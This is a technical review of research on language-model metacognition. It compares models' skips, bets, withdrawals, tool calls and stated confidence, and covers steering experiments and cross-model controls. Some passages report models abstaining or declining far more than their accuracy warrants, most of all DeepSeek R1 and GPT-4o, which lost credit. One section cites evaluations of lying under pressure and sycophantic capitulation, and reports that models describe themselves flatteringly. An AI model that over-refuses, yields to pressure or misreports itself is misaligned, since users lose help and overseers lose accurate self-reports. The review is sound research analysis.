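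The corrected figures for R1 allow a rough check across questions. R1 got 446 of the 452 two-choice items right. Of those 446 answers, it kept 24, bet on 39%, and chose WITHDRAW together with BET on 37%. The remaining 2% or so that it bet on are answers it kept, so it bet on roughly nine of the 24. That is nearly the same rate as the 39% for answers it withdrew. Allowing for rounding, φ is within about 0.1 of zero, well below 0.30, the highest value possible given how few answers R1 kept.

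This is surprising, since R1 has the highest agreement score in MIRROR. The two benchmarks use different prompts and questions, and R1's withdrawals here may reflect a general tendency that depends little on the individual question. Cacioli suggests that long reasoning raises enough doubts for the model to withdraw as a rule.

Other models combined WITHDRAW with BET far less often. The rate on right answers was 17% for Gemma 3 1B and 3% for GPT-5.4 nano, and Cacioli reports no higher rate for any of the rest. A low rate isn't strong evidence of agreement, because a model that keeps nearly every answer can rarely contradict itself in this way, and because it makes both decisions in the same conversation.

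### Deciding before the answer and after it

The sixth track of the battery has 72 free-text items, on which the model chooses beforehand whether to answer directly, take a hint or decline. Cacioli compared how often models answered directly with how well they withdrew wrong answers on the other five tracks. The correlation across the 20 models was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57. He acknowledges that 20 models are too few to show that the two abilities are independent.

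Spearman's correlation for the same data is −0.14, so the sign depends on how much weight extreme models get. Even a precise estimate near zero would be hard to interpret, because the two measures capture different things. The withdrawal measure compares wrong answers with right ones, so it is a form of discrimination. The share of direct answers is closer to a response policy, because it doesn't depend on which questions the model answers directly. A model with excellent self-knowledge should answer directly nearly all the time if the questions are easy for it and rarely if they are hard.

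The correlation compares implicit signals across models, and each signal comes from different questions, so Cacioli relies more on results from individual models. He says Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers well but don't use this ability to regulate their choices beforehand, while Claude Haiku 4.5 does both.

| Model | Extra withdrawals of wrong answers (percentage points) | Direct answers | Score on the sixth track |
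|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 98.6% | 0.910 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 84.7% | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 | 98.6% | 0.837 |

Half credit for a hint is worth taking only when a model's own chance of being right is below 50%. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 both answered 71 of the 72 questions directly, so their scores are close to their accuracy, about 91% for Sonnet and 84% for GPT-5.4. Models this accurate will rarely meet a question where their chance is that low, so they have good reason to answer directly.

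We can also estimate how much the models lost by not asking for hints. Sonnet got about six of its direct answers wrong. If it had known which ones, and if hints always worked, asking for hints on those questions would have earned it half a point each, or about 4 percentage points in total. GPT-5.4 got about 11 wrong, so it would have gained about 8 percentage points. The real loss was probably smaller, because a model with a 70% chance of being right on each of several questions should answer them all directly, even though it will get some wrong.

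The grading also overstated the number of wrong answers. In his reanalysis, Cacioli found that 83 of the 168 errors recorded across all models on this track were right answers in a different notation, such as "H₂O" where the answer key had "H2O".

The same estimate can lead a model to answer directly and then withdraw. If Sonnet estimates a 70% chance of being right, answering directly is better than taking a hint. On the other tracks, where withdrawing has no stated penalty, it may still be reasonable to withdraw an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong. An observer would see doubt only after the answer, even though the estimate never changed. Sonnet's choices are equally consistent with it ignoring the hint option. A fairer test would offer 90% credit for a right answer after a hint, which would raise the confidence needed to answer directly to as much as 0.9, or use questions that the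 model gets right about half the time.

It is also unclear whether Haiku regulates its choices better. It asked for a hint on ten of the 72 questions, but Cacioli doesn't report whether it would have failed those questions without one. Haiku was less accurate than Sonnet on the other tracks, so it had more reason to ask for help.

### Choices compared with stated confidence

Twenty models took both the battery and a test in which they stated their confidence, from 0 to 100, in answers to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports that the three Gemma 3 models passed the check on their decisions to keep or withdraw answers, but their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on MMLU (AUROCs of 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565). Cacioli found a correlation of −0.07 across models between sensitivity on the battery and discrimination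 on MMLU. This compares an implicit signal with a self-report, but the two tests also use different questions, so the subject matter could explain the mismatch.

Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each model the same questions in three formats. The first asks for a rating from 0 to 100, the second asks for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the third lets the model answer or pass, with the double penalty for errors. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three groups of factual questions and three groups of maths problems. They decided in advance that a correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats would count as evidence that all three measure the same thing.

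| Pair of formats | What it compares | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rating and label | Two self-reports | 0.126 |
| Rating and pass | Self-report and implicit signal | −0.069 |
| Label and pass | Self-report and implicit signal | 0.247 |

None of the pairs comes near 0.60. The models gave a rating of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and passed on the same question in the other format in 26.8% of those cases. Going by those ratings, answering would have had a higher expected score than passing, because a 90% chance of being right is well above the double penalty's 67% threshold.

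The low correlations partly reflect how little the ratings vary, but this can't be the main reason that ratings and passes failed to meet the requirement. If we count each rating only as above or below 90, and assume that the models passed on about 27% of all questions, φ between ratings and passes could be at most about 0.63, which would barely meet the requirement. The observed value is slightly below zero. The labels also agreed better with the passes than the ratings did, even though they have fewer possible values.

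The models' low accuracy gives some reason to trust the passes more than the ratings. On a subset of 842 questions with complete data, the models were right only 28% of the time, so a model that rates itself at 90 or more on nearly everything is far too confident. With a 2-point penalty for each error, it should probably have passed far more often than it did.

Even the largest of these models is also small by today's standards. The table gives one correlation for each pair of formats rather than one for each model, so differences in response policy between the models may have raised or lowered the figures. Passing is the only behavioural choice, so none of the three correlations measures whether two implicit signals agree.

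The same researchers also compared the labels with an internal signal, the output of a classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether repeated answers to a question would differ. Across all the test questions, the two correlated at only 0.086. After the researchers calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question group, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83.

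Calibration can produce such a rise without any new agreement about individual questions. Suppose a model gets 10% of a hard group of questions right and 60% of an easy group, and neither signal separates right answers from wrong ones within a group. Calibration replaces each confidence score with the success rate of answers with similar scores, so both signals become roughly 10% for every hard question and 60% for every easy one. The two signals now correlate almost perfectly, but only because both reflect each group's average difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues say that differences in difficulty account for most of the 0.83. A researcher who calibrated channels this way before comparing them would get a high agreement score almost automatically.

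### The effect of the prompt on a fixed answer

Two formats can disagree simply because the model gave a different answer in each. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ruled this out by holding the answer fixed. They asked five open models questions from four sets, requesting a best guess and the probability that it was right. They then measured *token confidence* for the same answer after different prompts. Token confidence is the average probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer.

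Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question, not much better than chance. It had an average of 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The stated probability scored 0.702 in both cases because the researchers kept it fixed. So for the same answers, stated confidence looks better than token confidence with the bare question and worse with the original prompt. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the prompt must have changed how the answers ranked by token confidence, as well as raising or lowering confidence overall.

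Most of the change came from the wording of the instructions. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the stated probability's advantage. Kim and Kang compare a self-report with the model's output probabilities across questions, and score each against the answer key rather than against the other.

Stated confidence was also sensitive to wording, and it responded more to how a right answer was written than to whether an answer was right. When models rated answers supplied by the researchers, replacing a correct answer with the question set's standard form of it raised stated confidence by an average of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the standard right one raised it by only 0.056.

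These results make Ackerman's highest correlation, nearly 0.5 between entropy and delegation, harder to interpret. He measured entropy in the baseline test, but the model decided whether to delegate after a much longer prompt about a teammate. If that prompt changed which questions the model was uncertain about, 0.5 understates how closely its decisions followed its uncertainty at the time. The effect may be modest, because Ackerman measured entropy on multiple-choice questions. When Kim and Kang gave models a list of options, changing the prompt shifted the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 for free-text answers, and it never changed which signal did better.

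## Whether the channels draw on one internal signal

If a model skips the same questions on which it bets little, both choices may depend on one estimate of its competence. But two separate habits, such as skipping long questions and betting little on long questions, could produce the same match. More behavioural data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because the researcher varies only the question. With access to the model's internals, a researcher can keep the question fixed, change one internal signal and see which choices change.

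A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. To find a direction associated with confidence, researchers average the activations from questions where the model is confident and subtract the average from questions where it isn't. In *activation steering*, they add a multiple of this difference, *v*, to the model's activations *h* on a new question:

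*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether the model will abstain, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes what the model does.

### Steering confidence to change abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a four-phase experiment using multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. In the first phase, the model must pick one of four answers. The researchers record its *calibrated token probability*, which is the probability it gives to the chosen answer, rescaled to match its success rate on other questions. They also ask for its verbal confidence in a separate call. They take both measures before giving the model the option to abstain, because that option would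 draw probability away from the answers. The token probability would then partly reflect the decision to abstain, which it is supposed to predict.

The second phase adds abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It had got 63.7% right when it had to answer everything, and it got 69.1% right of those it now chose to answer. Its token probability from the first phase had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text. (The difficulty score is GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 attempts with the options reshuffled, so it doesn't isolate the difficulty that all models share.)

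In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They ranked questions by a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and built the steering vector from 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one. They tested it on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

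This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the vector partly separates questions where Gemma was close to choosing the abstain option from those where it wasn't. The researchers included that probability deliberately, so that the vector would come from the setting where they applied it, but this means we can't tell whether the same vector would change a bet or a tool call.

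The researchers attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The first figure is hard to interpret because the measure of confidence is very close to the choice it is meant to explain. Gemma always picks the option with the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when the abstain option is more probable than the most probable real answer. The researchers measure the shift in confidence as the change in the difference between those two probabilities.

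In the fourth phase, the prompt tells the model to abstain when its confidence is below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, where it should have answered. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. How a model turns its confidence into a choice therefore depends heavily on the prompt's wording, as in Moon's experiments.

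Verbal confidence and token probability each helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for the other. The correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. So abstention seems to depend on more than the probability of the chosen answer. However, verbal confidence predicted whether the answer was right less well than token probability did.

### When the model forms its stated confidence

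Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model works out its confidence only on request or has already done so by the time it finishes answering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the activations at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence. The model can't look ahead, so its activations at that line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later.

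The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence didn't produce this drop, which suggests the activations carry information about confidence and not just the particular answer.

Steering just before the answer had no effect on the rating, even though probes in the abstention study explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence from Gemma's activations at that position. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the activations it reads affect what the model reports. If other channels use the state that forms after the answer, we would expect that state to affect bets and decisions to keep an answer more than decisions to skip a question before attempting it.

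### The decision-truth gap

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence in an answer with its decision to show that answer to a fictitious user or abstain. The model answers a question, then rates the answer in one call and makes the decision in another. The decision closely resembles Cacioli's choice between keeping and withdrawing an answer, so the experiment compares a self-report with one implicit signal.

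Kumaran asks which of two things a confidence signal predicts better, the decision or the correctness of the answer. The *decision-truth gap* is

AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

If a rating separates abstentions from commitments with an AUROC of 0.75 and right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60, the gap is +0.15. The table gives the results for four models that each answered two sets of questions without step-by-step reasoning.

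| Signal | Lowest gap | Highest gap | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, ten labels | +0.05 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Verbal confidence, 0 to 100 | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |

(The median for numeric confidence leaves out one case, in which Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time.)

The pattern also held in four reasoning models tested on four sets of questions. The gap for labelled confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. When Kumaran removed a warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry", GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for verbal confidence remained positive in nearly every case.

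Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would have a positive gap, so a positive gap alone does not show a failure of self-knowledge. In the earlier example, the model knows its exact chance of answering each question correctly, with chances spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, and abstains when the chance is below 0.5. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, because the model still gets 30% of the questions with a 70% chance wrong. The gap is therefore +0.17, about the same as the average of +0.16 that Kumaran found for verbal confidence across all models, question sets and prompts.

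### One estimate or two

Kumaran describes two accounts in which a threshold would produce a gap. In both, the model abstains when the rating falls below the threshold. In the first, the rating is a noisy reading of a single internal signal about whether the answer is right. In the second, the rating is the sum of that signal and a separate readiness to commit, which is unrelated to correctness.

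To separate the two accounts, Kumaran uses token probability as a stand-in for the signal about correctness. A regression predicts each rating from token probability, and subtracting this prediction from the rating leaves a *residual*, the part that token probability doesn't explain. According to Kumaran, the first account implies that the residual is noise and predicts nothing, while the second implies that it predicts abstention but not correctness. The table gives median AUROCs for labelled confidence and for the same analysis in reverse.

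| Residual | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, after removing token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, after removing verbal confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

This matches the second account. If the ratings contained extra knowledge about which answers were right, the first residual should have predicted correctness better than chance, but it didn't. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result either. On the factual questions, adding a difficulty score to the regression changed the share of predictive power that remained by less than two percentage points.

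But I don't think the test separates the two accounts as Kumaran describes them.

 

In the first account, the model abstains when the *rating* is low, and the rating includes the noise. The noise pushes some ratings below the threshold, so the residual predicts abstention without predicting correctness. This is the same pattern that is supposed to indicate a readiness to commit. If noise makes up only a tenth of the variation in a normally distributed rating, and the model abstains on half the questions, the residual predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.64, the same as the observed median.

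The first account predicts a useless residual only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. That is unlikely here, because the prompts for the rating and the decision open with the same text, and an error in judging that text could easily affect both. For example, a model might recognise a name in one of the options and overestimate its chance of being right. It would then rate the answer highly and commit to it, even if it had no separate readiness to commit.

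The residual is also nearly identical to the original rating. Labelled confidence and token probability had rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.39, so controlling for token probability removes about 3% to 15% of the variation in the ratings. It isn't surprising that the residual still predicts the decision. The analysis shows that ratings and decisions share something that token probability doesn't capture and that doesn't track correctness. This could be a readiness to commit or the errors in a single estimate.

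### Directions for decision and correctness

Kumaran also trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer, before the model was given the prompt about abstaining. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

The early prediction is less remarkable because the instructions in the decision prompt are the same for every question. Whatever makes Gemma abstain on one question and not another must already be in the question, the options and the answer. The probe shows that this information is easy to read at one position. Kumaran compares this with the end of the question, where the decision probe reached only 0.68, and infers that the signal emerges largely after the model commits to an answer. But at the end of the question the model has not yet seen the options, so seeing them could explain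 the improvement.

The two probes point in almost perpendicular directions. The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it was −0.01, and in Gemma 3 27B it was −0.025. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a similar result by Miao and Ungar, who found that a probe for accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind verbal confidence.

A cosine near zero is a weak result on its own, because two random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. On these questions, Gemma 4 also abstained after 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to correctness. We would therefore expect probes for abstention and correctness to have different directions. Qwen 3 235B would be a more informative case on the harder exam questions, where it abstained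 after 18.1% of right answers and 40.5% of wrong ones.

Kumaran then built one steering vector from questions with high and low verbal confidence, and another from questions with high and low token probability. In Gemma 4, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran removed the part of each vector that lay along the other, and added the remainder to the activations at the end of the decision prompt. Steering towards low confidence with the verbal-confidence remainder made Gemma abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The token-probability remainder also changed abstention.

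The verbal-confidence vector comes from a prompt that never mentions abstaining, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment. The result is therefore better evidence that the confidence rating and the decision whether to abstain share a cause.

If both vectors still change abstention after their overlap is subtracted, that is not good evidence for two separate causes, because the subtraction doesn't fully remove what they share. Suppose that only one direction affects abstention, and that each measured vector is the sum of that direction and a different, unrelated component. If the two vectors are equally long and have a cosine of 0.4, subtracting the overlap removes only 40% of the shared direction from each, so both remainders would still change abstention. A partial correlation that controls for a noisy measure of difficulty has the same problem. In Gemma 3, the two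 vectors were so similar (a cosine of about 0.80) that Kumaran did not try to separate them.

### Output consistency and accuracy

Even a signal that several channels share need not be an estimate of the chance of being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They define accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They compare it with *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

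consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options).

A model's accuracy and consistency can differ widely. If a model puts 97% of its probability on one wrong option and 1% on each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics they hadn't trained on, though the researchers read confidence from a trained probe instead of asking for a number. The models had learned two different signals, depending on the questions. The table shows how closely Qwen3.5-9B's trained estimate followed each signal.

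| Questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model gave high estimates to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training material, since its difficulty fell between levels the model had already been trained on. Models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency on science or medicine questions. Across the datasets, estimates followed accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training questions and consistency more closely on distant ones. During training, estimates also began to track consistency before they tracked accuracy.

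Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect its own consistency on any question, but learns its accuracy on a subject much as an outside observer would, from examples of its successes and failures. Their question-by-question analysis averages results over all ten models, so it can't show how specific this knowledge is to each one. The training also leaves the network able to make predictions but not to answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's ordinary choices use either signal.

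Other evidence makes consistency a plausible source for those choices. Ackerman's entropy measures the same quantity in reverse, falling as consistency rises, and in his best model it was more closely related to delegation than correctness was. If skips, bets and tool calls all followed consistency, they would agree very well on questions that a model confidently gets wrong, because the model would answer, bet high and not call any tools.

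### Steering several channels at once

Researchers have found directions that control individual channels, but they usually build each direction from the channel they want to control. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) ranked questions by the probability that a model would begin its reply with a tool call, then used the difference in activations between the top and bottom groups as the steering direction. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of questions. Strong steering raised this to 82%, and strong steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

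The extra searches went mainly to questions about obscure people and things. Without steering, the model answered only 29% of the factual questions correctly and searched for almost none of them. It may therefore have had some information about which facts it lacked, hidden by its tendency not to call tools. But obscure questions are hard for most models, so the pattern could reflect shared difficulty instead of self-knowledge.

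Influences that have little to do with competence also affect these channels. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that the prompt's layout creates a strong tendency to call a tool when there is a task to do, and that a request for analysis suppresses this tendency. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) changes abstention by steering along a direction for whether a question can be answered from the accompanying text. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety. Only missing knowledge directly concerns what the model can do, so two abstentions may have different causes.

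No published study appears to have steered a model along a single direction and measured its opt-outs, tool calls and choices between easy and hard tasks. Kumaran's verbal-confidence vector would be a good starting point, because it isn't derived from any of these three behaviours. If they all depend on the signal it represents, steering towards low confidence should make the model opt out, call tools and choose easy tasks more often.

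A direction for general caution would have the same effects, so the experiment would need a control. For example, the model could also choose on behalf of a smaller model, as in the multitrait-multimethod design. A direction for general caution should change both sets of choices about equally, while one for the model's own competence should mainly change the choices it makes for itself. The prompts would also have to leave room for change in every channel, since a model that already calls a calculator for every sum can't call it more often when its confidence falls.

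## Comparing models fairly

DeepSeek R1 has the highest agreement score in MIRROR and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest, but this doesn't show that R1 has the more coherent picture of its own abilities. R1's channels could agree simply because they all respond to how hard a question would look to any model. Gemini's channels could fail to agree because it answers almost everything, so its choices vary little. The published scores can't rule out either explanation.

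### How much confidence models share

Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer each question on six benchmarks, then compared these yes-or-no judgements with the models' performance. For one benchmark, SQuAD, Moran and Whiting removed the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with each question, so a model had to judge whether it could answer from memory.

On SQuAD, a single factor explains about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The models mostly agree on which questions look hard, and differ mainly in how hard a question must look before they say no. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier account of the same project with 19 models, reports a steering experiment that illustrates this. The researchers steered a small model, Mistral-7B, along one direction between its yes and no judgements. By changing only the strength of the steering, they could match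 each of the 19 models' judgements about 80% of the time. (This is less impressive for a model that says yes to nearly everything, since a constant yes would match it too.)

Shared confidence is reasonable if the same questions are hard for every model, and performance on SQuAD also has a large shared factor. Moran and Whiting therefore checked whether models have low confidence on the questions they get wrong. They repeated the check on only "contentious" questions, which 10% to 90% of models answer correctly and 10% to 90% say they can answer.

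| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contentious questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| OmniMath | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MathBench | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Removing the questions that nearly all models agree on makes the link between confidence and performance much weaker. In one clear exception, Moran and Whiting asked models that had solved a MathBench problem whether they could have solved it without the extra information provided, and the correlation hardly changed (0.36 and 0.34).

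Some of the drop is a statistical effect of the filter. Removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which lowers the correlation. If a filter removed the top and bottom 10% of normally distributed scores on one variable, a correlation of 0.59 would fall to about 0.44 even if the underlying relationship stayed the same. Moran and Whiting filter on both variables, which lowers it further. The fall to almost zero on OmniMath and MathBench is harder to explain this way, though these are among the benchmarks where Moran and Whiting treat the factor analysis as exploratory.

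These correlations describe the models as a group. To test for self-knowledge in individual models, Moran and Whiting took pairs in which one model predicted it could answer a question and the other predicted it couldn't, and checked whether the first did better. The average score was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, where 0 means no relationship. Even this small effect disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A strong model that always predicts success will usually outperform a weak one that always predicts failure, even though their predictions carry no information about particular questions.

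The average was higher on MathBench, at 0.072, and the effect remained when only similar models were compared. But it came almost entirely from pairs with one reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. Such models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they want to measure what a model can tell about its ability without attempting the problem.

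Agreement across channels is harder to interpret when a model can reason before it responds. The model could try to solve the question afresh in every conversation and base its skip, bet or tool call on how that went, which is often a sensible way to decide. Its channels would then agree because the same calculation keeps succeeding or failing, even if the model had no prior estimate of its ability.

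Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models per benchmark to judge each question 20 times, and used the share of yes judgements to predict which questions the model would get right. In six of seven cases, the average judgement of all the models predicted this better. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group and 0.62 for Haiku's own judgements. This comparison favours the group because different models make partly different mistakes, which cancel out in the average, while asking one model 20 times mostly repeats the same mistakes.

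Moran and Whiting also tested something closer to an implicit signal, a simple classifier trained on features of the question and of the text a model wrote while judging itself, such as its length and the number of hedging words. On three of the six benchmarks, this classifier predicted right answers better than the model's own judgements did. On legal questions its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for Gemini Flash's judgements and 0.66 for a classifier that used the question alone. MIRROR's free-answer channel uses similar features, so it may contain information that models don't express in a yes or no answer. However, the classifier needed an answer key for training, and the result doesn't show whether the information is specific to one model.

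### Predicting oneself and predicting a typical assistant

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's statements about its own behaviour are really about that model. Their nine evaluations cover behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who objects to a correct answer. For the latter, they measured how often each of 12 models gave in on each school or university subject, asked the model to predict those rates, and correlated the predictions with the measurements.

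| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The last two rows benefit from averaging, as Moran and Whiting's group judgements do. The result is similar in a comparison without averaging, where a model's predictions about itself correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Asking a model about itself instead of AI agents in general mostly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw the exact questions predicted rates 0.09 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for themselves.

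A model can only show self-knowledge where it differs from other models, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and let *c* be the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

For example, the share is 0.56 when *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9. It was only about 0.04 in the evaluation closest to our topic, where models predict their accuracy in different subjects, because much the same subjects are hard for different models. We therefore learn little about a model's self-knowledge when its predictions there are no more accurate for itself than for others. The share was far higher in some evaluations of how models follow policies in longer tasks, reaching about 0.97.

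After controlling for other models' average behaviour, a model's predictions correlated weakly with its own behaviour (0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Blandfort and Pawar caution that even this may not be self-knowledge. A model might be good at judging how assistants in general respond to particular questions, in ways that these models' average doesn't capture.

Moran and Whiting asked for explicit judgements, as did Blandfort and Pawar, so it is only an inference that skips, bets and tool calls also depend mostly on shared difficulty. It is plausible because the model sees the same question and could use the same cues. But Ackerman found that models' decisions to delegate were still weakly related to their own accuracy after he controlled for a question's visible features, so implicit choices may reflect slightly more self-knowledge than statements do.

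### Questions that models disagree about

There is also evidence that models have some information about their own competence that other models lack. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict, from the activations a question produced, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. On the full question sets, however, probes that read another model's activations generally did about as well as probes that read the model's own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found a similar result for two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. After training on records of right and wrong answers, each model could predict the other's success from the question alone about as well as its own.

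Ashuach and colleagues point out that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. When they looked only at questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations gave better predictions by about 5%. All three models showed this advantage on factual questions, but none did in maths.

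These results are compatible with those of Moran and Whiting. A model's activations could contain a little information about which facts it has learned, even if its yes-or-no judgements don't reflect it. We would still need to test the behavioural channels directly to see whether this information affects which questions the model skips.

### Subtracting other models' signals

Researchers could test for model-specific agreement by having a group of models answer the same questions in the same channels. They would then take the following steps for each model:

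1. For every question and channel, average the signals of all the other models.
2. Use these averages, from all five channels, to predict the model's own signal in each channel.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual signal, leaving a remainder.
4. Correlate the remainders between channels.

Suppose 90% of the other models skip a question. If the model we are studying skips it too, that is close to the prediction, and the remainder is only about 0.1. If only 5% of the others skip a question and this model skips it, the remainder is about 0.95. If the model also bets little on that question and looks up the answer, its channels agree in a way that shared difficulty doesn't explain.

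The comparison group has to be large enough to estimate shared difficulty well. If the signals of any two models correlate at 0.3, the average over four models has a reliability of about 0.63, compared with about 0.87 for 15 models. Subtracting the four-model average would leave much of the shared difficulty in the data, where it could be mistaken for self-knowledge. Close relatives of the model being tested are also a problem, because subtracting a near-copy's signals would remove the knowledge we want to measure. Blandfort and Pawar left out versions of the same underlying model for this reason.

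A simpler check is to compare a model's skips with other models' bets as well as its own. If the skips correlate at 0.40 with the model's own bets and at 0.38 with other models' bets, nearly all the agreement is shared across models. The check works best when the models' bets are similarly reliable, since noisier bets from the other models would lower the cross-model correlation.

Comparisons should control separately for visible features of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would be consistent, and compared them with a classifier that saw only the question's words. In nine of 11 cases with factual questions, the probe was no better than the word classifier at the layer where the probe first became informative. Researchers could subtract the word classifier's predictions along with the other models' signals.

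Any agreement that remains could still come from a habit peculiar to one model. For example, a model might avoid questions about percentages in every channel even though it answers them well. The last step is therefore to check whether the remainders predict errors that the model makes and other models don't. Wang's trial records would be enough for a first attempt if they include all five channels for most of the 16 models.

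### Response policy in two benchmarks

DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also tested on Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, which lets models withdraw answers and, on a separate track, decline questions before answering.

| Measure | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MIRROR: agreement score | 0.356 | −0.061 |
| MIRROR: confident failure rate | 0.387 | 0.937 |
| Battery: answers kept | 1–9%, depending on the track | At least 95% |
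| Battery: choice before answering | Declined 98.6% | Answered at least 97% directly |

R1 was the more cautious model in both benchmarks, even when caution lowered its score. It declined nearly every question on the separate track, so it earned only about a quarter of the available credit, although it was almost always right on the other tracks. Moran and Whiting also found that a model's tendency to say yes partly carries over from one benchmark to another, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. In their data, Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

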